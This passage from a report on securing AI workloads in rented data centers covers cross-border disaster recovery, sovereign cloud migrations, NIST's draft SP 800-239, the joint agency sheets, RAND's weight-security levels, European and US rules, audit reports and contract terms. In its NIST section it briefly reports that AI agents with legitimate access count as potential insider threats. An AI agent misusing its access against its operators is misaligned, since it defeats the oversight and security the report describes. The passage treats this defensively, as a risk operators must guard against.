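
Keeping all copies of the data in one country makes it harder to recover from a disaster. A second site in the same country is enough to recover from many accidents, such as the fire that destroyed an OVHcloud data center. PREMI3NS uses three independent data centers in France for this reason.

Some failures affect a whole country. In April 2025, a blackout cut power to almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal for hours. A provider with all its data centers in Spain would have had to run every one of them on backup generators at the same time.

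The AWS European Sovereign Cloud has only one full region, in Germany. AWS plans smaller sites in Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal, but they will offer only some services and connect to the German region for the rest. Customers' accounts do not work in other AWS regions, so they cannot simply switch to one in an emergency.

Thales is building a second sovereign region with Google's technology in Germany. Aviation Defence Universe's *Thales announces strategic partnership with Google Cloud* says it should be generally available by the end of 2026 and will let customers recover from a disaster in one country by using the region in the other. This would protect against a fire or a blackout, but a faulty update could disrupt both regions because they will use identical technology.

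ICLE therefore recommends designing systems that can move between providers, and warns that concentrating critical work among a few European companies creates a new risk. The hospital could keep an encrypted backup with a second provider and test whether the model runs there. The backup needs separate administrator accounts so that intruders like those in the Storm-0501 attack cannot delete it along with the original.

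If the law forbids readable records from leaving Germany, the hospital may still be able to store an encrypted copy abroad if it keeps the key in Germany. It would have to check this with its regulator, since encrypted patient records can still count as personal data. It would also need a copy of the key somewhere the same disaster cannot reach.

### Moving to a sovereign service

Published accounts of migrations cover time and effort more than cost. Alice & Bob, a French company that builds quantum computers, began evaluating PREMI3NS in mid-2025 and plans to finish its move by early 2027. By March 2026, four of its roughly 15 internal services were running there. Patience reports that its engineers found the move fairly easy because they already knew Google's cloud, but the company wanted smaller GPU rentals and more detailed bills.

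Orange's business services division analysed more than 400 applications before starting to move 70 percent of its internal IT to Bleu, according to Converge Digest. It chose a different service, Cloud Avenue, for its critical data, even though Orange co-owns Bleu. This suggests that a large organisation may need more than one level of separation, and that sorting applications by sensitivity is a substantial part of the work.

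Choosing a provider can take years, as it did for France's Health Data Hub, which stores French residents' health data. In 2023, France's data protection authority and courts concluded that only Microsoft had the technical and operational ability to run the hub. Propp reported in June 2026 that France had recently decided to move it to a French provider.

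## What security bodies and regulators ask for

No single standard covers the security of an AI workload on rented infrastructure, from physical access to the building to the law that applies to the data. Security agencies, standards bodies and industry groups have each published guidance on parts of this, nearly all of it voluntary. Binding rules mostly require large companies to manage risk and report incidents, and include little on how to isolate tenants or protect model weights. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found no separate effort to set cybersecurity requirements for AI data centers, so it proposed a six-layer framework.

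### NIST's draft for AI data centers

The US government's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. NIST's first response was SP 800-239, a draft by Guo of its Computer Security Division and Tomlinson of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST published the draft on July 27, 2026, and took comments until September 25. No final version had appeared by early December.

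The draft divides the computing environment into four zones, which it adapts from an earlier NIST design for supercomputers:

| Zone | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Computing | Servers, GPUs and other accelerators, and the fast networks between them |
| Data storage | Datasets, models and checkpoints, on several kinds of storage |
| Access | Logins, the gateway that receives requests to models, and machines that move data in and out |
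| Management | Systems that configure and monitor everything else, schedule jobs and keep logs |

The access zone does much more in an AI data center than in a supercomputer, because it handles requests to models and exchanges data with outside systems.

The draft lists 14 kinds of threat and challenge. Many are familiar, such as altered firmware, container escapes and data left in GPU memory, but others get less attention elsewhere. A defective chip can return a wrong result without reporting an error, which may spoil a training run even without an attacker. AI agents count as potential insiders because they act on their own with legitimate access. Training one model across several data centers exposes the connections between them to interception.

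Its recommendations fall under six headings:

- Protect the access zone, with logs of queries and answers and checks on incoming prompts.
- Monitor how people use data and models, and keep records that an auditor can examine.
- Combine zero trust with hardware roots of trust and confidential computing.
- Require human approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into service.
- Design jobs to continue when hardware fails.
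- Build security, and ways to verify it, into the data center from the start.

These are still general. The draft does not explain how to clean a server between customers, when two tenants may share a GPU or how to encrypt a link between sites. Guo and Tomlinson present it as groundwork for more detailed guidelines, and an operator should read it that way.

The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the NIST draft is voluntary for private companies but could end up in government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have. The firm adds that the draft describes security as a responsibility shared by operators, tenants and model owners but puts most of the emphasis on operators. Wiley Rein has an interest in the outcome, since it helps companies submit comments to NIST and wants the final version to be flexible. Its reading is fair, though,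 because most of the measures concern systems that a tenant cannot configure.

### What the draft leaves to others

The draft excludes the site perimeter, the building, the systems that manage power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel. It leaves these to a related effort, although it does describe supply-chain and insider threats. It therefore covers almost none of the work of a colocation landlord that rents out cages, power and cooling.

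NIST has begun to look at these subjects. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*, the programme for a July 2026 workshop, listed facility construction, building systems, supply chains, and physical and personnel security among its topics. In September, NIST released a draft revision of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), with comments due by November 30. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, and the guide covers building automation and door access systems. But it is written for everything from water plants to freight railways, and its announcement does not connect it to SP 800-239. For a tenant choosing a building today, the UK's data center guidance remains more useful.

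### Two joint sheets from government agencies

In April 2024 the NSA, with other US agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. It is for organisations that run somebody else's model on their own premises or in a private cloud, like the hospital that licenses a model from a vendor. The hospital would have to get a threat model from the vendor, check that nobody had altered the software or the weights, and run the model inside a hardened container or virtual machine.

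The sheet is unusually specific about weights. It tells organisations to keep them in a separate, tightly restricted part of the network, disable unneeded hardware connections, and guard against side channels. It also suggests using a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device for storing encryption keys. An HSM cannot store a terabyte of weights, so in practice it would hold the key that decrypts them.

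*AI Data Security*, which a similar group of agencies published in May 2025, focuses on datasets. It covers untrustworthy data suppliers, malicious changes to data, and data that gradually stops resembling the real world. The sheet advises organisations to record where data came from, use hashes to detect changes, and sign each approved revision with a quantum-resistant signature. It also recommends strong encryption and securely erasing drives before reusing or discarding them.

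Eclypsium, which sells firmware security, complains that the 2025 sheet mentions secure hardware only a few times. The criticism still matters for rented servers. A hospital could follow the sheet's advice on hashes and encryption and still lose its records if somebody had tampered with the server that decrypts them.

### A profile, a matrix and two top-ten lists

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework describes the results a security programme should achieve, such as knowing which equipment an organisation has and being able to recover from an attack. The Cyber AI Profile applies this framework to AI. The preliminary draft (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) was open for comment from December 16, 2025 to January 30, 2026. The profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It supplements existing NIST frameworks and control standards. It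 can help a hospital set priorities, but it lists desired results and does not specify technical settings such as the membership type for an InfiniBand partition.

The AI Controls Matrix, released in July 2025 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, is more detailed. It lists 243 controls in 18 areas, building on the group's older matrix for cloud services and adding an area for model security. It indicates which party should carry out each control, such as the cloud provider, the company that supplies the model or the one that builds the application. This is useful when several parties are involved, because each may assume that another has done the work.

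The matrix also covers some sovereignty questions. Under the cloud controls it builds on, providers should document where they process and store data, and explain how they respond when law enforcement demands personal data. The German hospital would then know what its provider intends to do, but this documentation could not stop a US court from issuing an order.

In 2026, OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of software risks, put out a list devoted to GPU clouds, the *Top 10 Neocloud & AI Data Center Security Risks*. The security company Lava Labs has a list with a similar title, whose entries it calls "Forge". SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* gives all ten:

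1. compromised firmware and hardware;
2. weaknesses in networks and the links between GPUs;
3. unsafe tenant isolation and reuse of resources;
4. an insecure management plane;
5. compromise of the supply chain;
6. insecure building and facility systems;
7. insecure handling of data and other files;
8. gaps in certification and provider transparency;
9. insecure operational services;
10. slow patching and lack of early warning about flaws.

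SecurityWeek attributes the Forge list to Lava Labs alone and does not mention OWASP. The two lists' overlapping subjects and titles suggest a connection, but none is confirmed, so a provider should not present a check against the Forge list as compliance with OWASP's.

Lava Labs ranks its risks mainly by severity. The first five are hard to detect and can affect a whole cluster. Slow patching comes last because it is the easiest to find and fix and the least likely to be catastrophic for tenants. The audit by Nanos and colleagues gives a reason to doubt ranking it last. On the cluster where they ran code across the boundary between two accounts, all the software was more than two years out of date. Slow patching may do little harm by itself, but it leaves the more serious weaknesses open.

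### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, each based on the attacker it should withstand. These levels are still the most common shorthand for how well a developer protects its weights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
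| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND also suggested security measures for each level. Implementing them does not prove that the weights are safe from that level's attacker, because the levels rest on expert judgement and nobody can easily test a company against a billion-dollar operation.

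Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used the scale in 2025 to recommend stronger security as its models reach more dangerous capabilities. The SL5 Task Force is working out what the highest level would require in practice. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most leading developers were completing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4. The talk is undated, and the speaker says companies do not publish this information, so the estimate is a poor guide to where they stand now.

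A tenant cannot reach a security level by securing only its own part of the system. If an insider at the GPU cloud can read the weights through a BMC, the tenant has not met SL3. SL4 would be even harder to meet in a shared hall, where a foreign agency might rent a cage.

### Why common standards fit AI training badly

The Foundation for American Innovation's gap analysis, *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, surveyed widely used standards in February 2026, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls, ISO 27001, SOC 2 and the Cloud Security Alliance's matrices. Its main finding is that the most common standards were not designed for AI training, though many of their controls still apply.

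The analysis identifies gaps in six areas:

| Area | Why existing standards fall short |
|---|---|
| Traffic | They assume that the important traffic crosses the perimeter, while training traffic mostly stays inside |
| Management plane | One compromised controller can affect an entire cluster |
| Hardware and firmware | Buyers depend on a few suppliers and have little bargaining power |
| Checkpoints | A recovery file is also a portable copy of the model |
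| Detection and response | Common monitoring tools may not keep up, and stopping a job is expensive |
| Physical security | Few standards outside classified work deal adequately with signals escaping from hardware |

The cost of stopping a job can discourage a proper investigation. If 10,000 GPUs cost $3 an hour each, pausing them for a day costs:

10,000 × $3 × 24 = $720,000

The analysis recommends writing response plans in advance for theft of weights, poisoned checkpoints and sabotage of training, because a security team that sees a suspicious login will be under pressure to let a running job continue. It also recommends treating the management plane as a "Tier-0" network, the category for systems whose compromise would expose everything else.

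For the standards themselves, it proposes an overlay, which adapts an established set of controls to a particular setting. Under SP 800-53, for example, organisations should monitor and control traffic at important internal boundaries. A company can do that with a firewall in an office network, but a GPU fabric has no place for one. An overlay could instead require partitions enforced by the switches, with automatic checks for errors. Guo and Tomlinson also plan to use an overlay, building on an existing NIST one for supercomputers.

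The gap analysis covers only data centers with one owner and one tenant, used to train the most advanced models. This scope keeps the analysis manageable but leaves out tenant isolation, the main problem for a GPU cloud. Its conclusions about BMCs and checkpoints apply reasonably well to shared sites, but an overlay based on it alone would need an additional section on isolating tenants.

### How the documents compare

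The table compares what each document emphasises. A general document may touch on a subject without giving instructions an operator could follow.

| Document | Building | Firmware | Tenant isolation | Weights | Links between sites | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-239 (draft) | Excluded | Major threat; hardware root of trust | Threats described; few instructions | Theft, monitoring, confidential computing | Threat described | Privacy law and reports on data location |
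| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Little | Some hardware protections | Containers and virtual machines | Detailed storage advice | General network protection | Not a focus |
| *AI Data Security* | Little | Little | Access controls | Little; focuses on data | Encryption in transit | Not a focus |
| Cyber AI Profile (draft) | General | General | General | Part of securing AI systems | General | Not a focus |
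| AI Controls Matrix | Data center controls | General | Separation of cloud customers | Model security controls | Encrypted transfers | Data location and legal requests |
| Lava Labs' Forge list | Sixth risk | First risk | Third risk | Partly, under handling of files | Mainly links inside a cluster | Not on the list |
| RAND's levels | Stricter at higher levels | Part of hardware security | Secondary | Main subject | Limits on routes out | State theft, not legal orders |
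| Gap analysis | Physical security and escaping signals | Major gap | Excluded | Major gap, especially checkpoints | Not among the main gaps | Not a focus |

Even the documents most concerned with foreign states focus on data theft, and few cover states that obtain data with a court order. A tenant worried about both has to combine security guidance with something like the EU's proposed assurance levels or France's SecNumCloud. These documents also cover links between sites in little detail, and the NSA's older hybrid-cloud sheet is more practical on that subject.

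### Rules that bind data centers in Europe

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. It also gives EU supervisors power over technology providers that the financial sector depends on. In November 2025, the supervisors named 19 companies in their first list of critical providers. The list includes Amazon, Google, Microsoft and two large colocation firms, Equinix and Digital Realty, but no specialist GPU cloud.

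Supervisors can inspect a critical provider's premises, demand documents and recommend changes. They can fine a provider that does not cooperate up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A provider is designated as critical because its failure would disrupt the financial system, so the designation does not certify that it is secure.

NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, applies more broadly. It covers cloud companies and providers of data center services, including colocation, generally if they have at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in turnover. Data centers that a company runs only for itself do not count. Providers have to manage risks from their own suppliers and control physical access. After a serious incident, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours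 and a final report within a month. The largest providers can be fined up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. NIS2 may also apply to the German hospital, which would then have to consider the security of the GPU cloud it hires.

The UK named data centers part of its critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which brought government support but no new legal duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add legal duties. As introduced in November 2025, it covers data centers with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the site only for its own business. A server with eight H100 GPUs draws about 10 kilowatts, so 100 such servers would reach the lower threshold. The bill has the same 24-hour and 72-hour incident-reporting deadlines as NIS2 and also requires data center operators to tell customers about incidents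 likely to harm them. Fines could reach £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover.

These laws make operators responsible for adequate security and leave most of the details to regulators and standards. None of them sets a technical test for whether two tenants on a GPU are separated.

### Rules for model weights in the United States

The American rules on model weights focus on developers. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on July 6, 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, most of the act's duties fall on developers that build the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million, and many of those duties start only in 2028.

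These developers need a written framework for managing serious risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* covers "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased" most naturally means weights the developer has not published, so it would probably cover a model that customers can use online but not download.

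*Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* (Nee), a legal commentary, describes this as a requirement to adopt safeguards against theft and tampering. The clause does not name a particular safeguard, so a developer could choose confidential computing, its own building or a strict contract with a GPU cloud. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that California and New York already had similar laws, but Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit. An auditor may well ask how the developer knows that its cloud provider protects the weights, so some of these demands could reach operators through their contracts.

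In January 2025, the U.S. Commerce Department issued export controls that covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The rule would have required companies that wanted general permission to build large data centers abroad to meet security conditions, including separate servers for controlled weights. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

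*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a report recommending that the federal government give AI this status and make CISA the lead agency for protecting models and data centers. The designation would give the industry access to federal services and tools, but would not by itself create rules for how operators separate their tenants.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 reports prove

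Customers can rarely inspect a provider themselves, so most rely on outside assessments. For a SOC 2 report, a company describes its system and lists its controls, and an accountant gives an opinion on them against criteria for security and, if the company chooses, availability, confidentiality, privacy or accurate processing. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

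ISO 27001 certifies a management system. The organisation has to identify its risks, choose controls, assign responsibility and keep improving the system. The current version lists 93 controls, and the organisation can leave some out if it explains why. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year.

Both give good evidence that a company writes security procedures and follows them, but neither shows that an attacker cannot get from one tenant's servers to another's. Suppose a GPU cloud has a control requiring engineers to review network changes. The auditor might pick 25 changes and find a signed review for each. The control could still pass even if every reviewer missed that customers were full members of the default InfiniBand partition.

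A SOC 2 report can have a larger gap in its scope because it may leave out subcontractors' controls. A GPU cloud can exclude the controls of the company that owns its building, and the hospital would then need a second report from that company. Many reports also list tasks that customers must do themselves, such as removing former employees' accounts, and the auditor's conclusions assume that customers do them.

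Before relying on a report, a tenant should check:

- whether it covers the exact service and data center the tenant will use;
- when the audit period ended;
- which subcontractors it leaves out;
- which tests failed and how the company responded;
- whether any of the controls deal with BMCs, GPU fabrics and the cleaning of servers between customers.

A provider usually shares a SOC 2 report only under a confidentiality agreement. Customers can't answer any of these questions from a logo on its website. A recent penetration test in which testers tried to cross from one customer's account into another's is better evidence about tenant isolation.

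### Contract terms that fill the gaps

A contract can give a tenant information and rights that a certificate does not, although it cannot fix weak isolation. DORA is a useful model even for companies outside finance. It requires financial companies' contracts to specify where the provider will process data, whether it can subcontract, and how the customer gets its data back if the provider goes out of business. Contracts for critical functions must also give the customer, its chosen auditor and its regulator the right to inspect the provider.

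Applied to an AI workload, the main terms might look like this:

| Term | What the contract should provide |
|---|---|
| Audit rights | Inspection of the tenant's cage or servers; evidence of firmware, partition and storage settings; a retest after serious failures |
| Breach notice | A deadline in hours, starting when the provider suspects an incident; coverage of management systems and logs as well as customer files |
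| Subcontractors | A list that includes the building owner and remote support firms; notice before changes; a right to object or leave; the same security duties for each subcontractor |
| Proof of deletion | A deadline; the method used; serial numbers of drives; confirmation for caches, checkpoints, logs and backups |

Audit rights need limits in a shared building, because one tenant's inspector should not see another's equipment. Several customers can jointly appoint one auditor, which also spreads the cost. Audit rights are most useful if the contract lets the tenant leave when the provider fails to fix the problems an auditor finds.

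Deadlines for breach notices add up along a chain of suppliers. If the landlord has 72 hours to tell the GPU cloud and the GPU cloud has another 72 to tell the hospital, the hospital may not hear about an intruder in the cage for six days. Under the GDPR, the hospital normally has 72 hours to notify its regulator after it learns of a personal data breach. In this example, that period starts only when the hospital is told, although the patients have been exposed since the breach. A 24-hour limit at each step would cut the maximum delay in telling the hospital to two days.

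A deletion certificate is only the provider's statement that it deleted the data, so the tenant should ask for a sample of the records that support it. The contract should also state how long backups last, since a provider may need weeks to overwrite them.

A developer that rents thousands of GPUs can negotiate all of this, and Nanos and colleagues report that security chiefs at newer AI companies are joining the negotiations with GPU clouds. A small tenant may have to accept standard terms, but it can still compare them between providers before it uploads anything, and keep its most sensitive data away from a provider that will not name its subcontractors.

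The model's vendor may have no contract with the GPU cloud. In that case, to learn of a breach that exposed its weights, the vendor has to require the hospital to obtain these rights from the cloud and pass on any notice.
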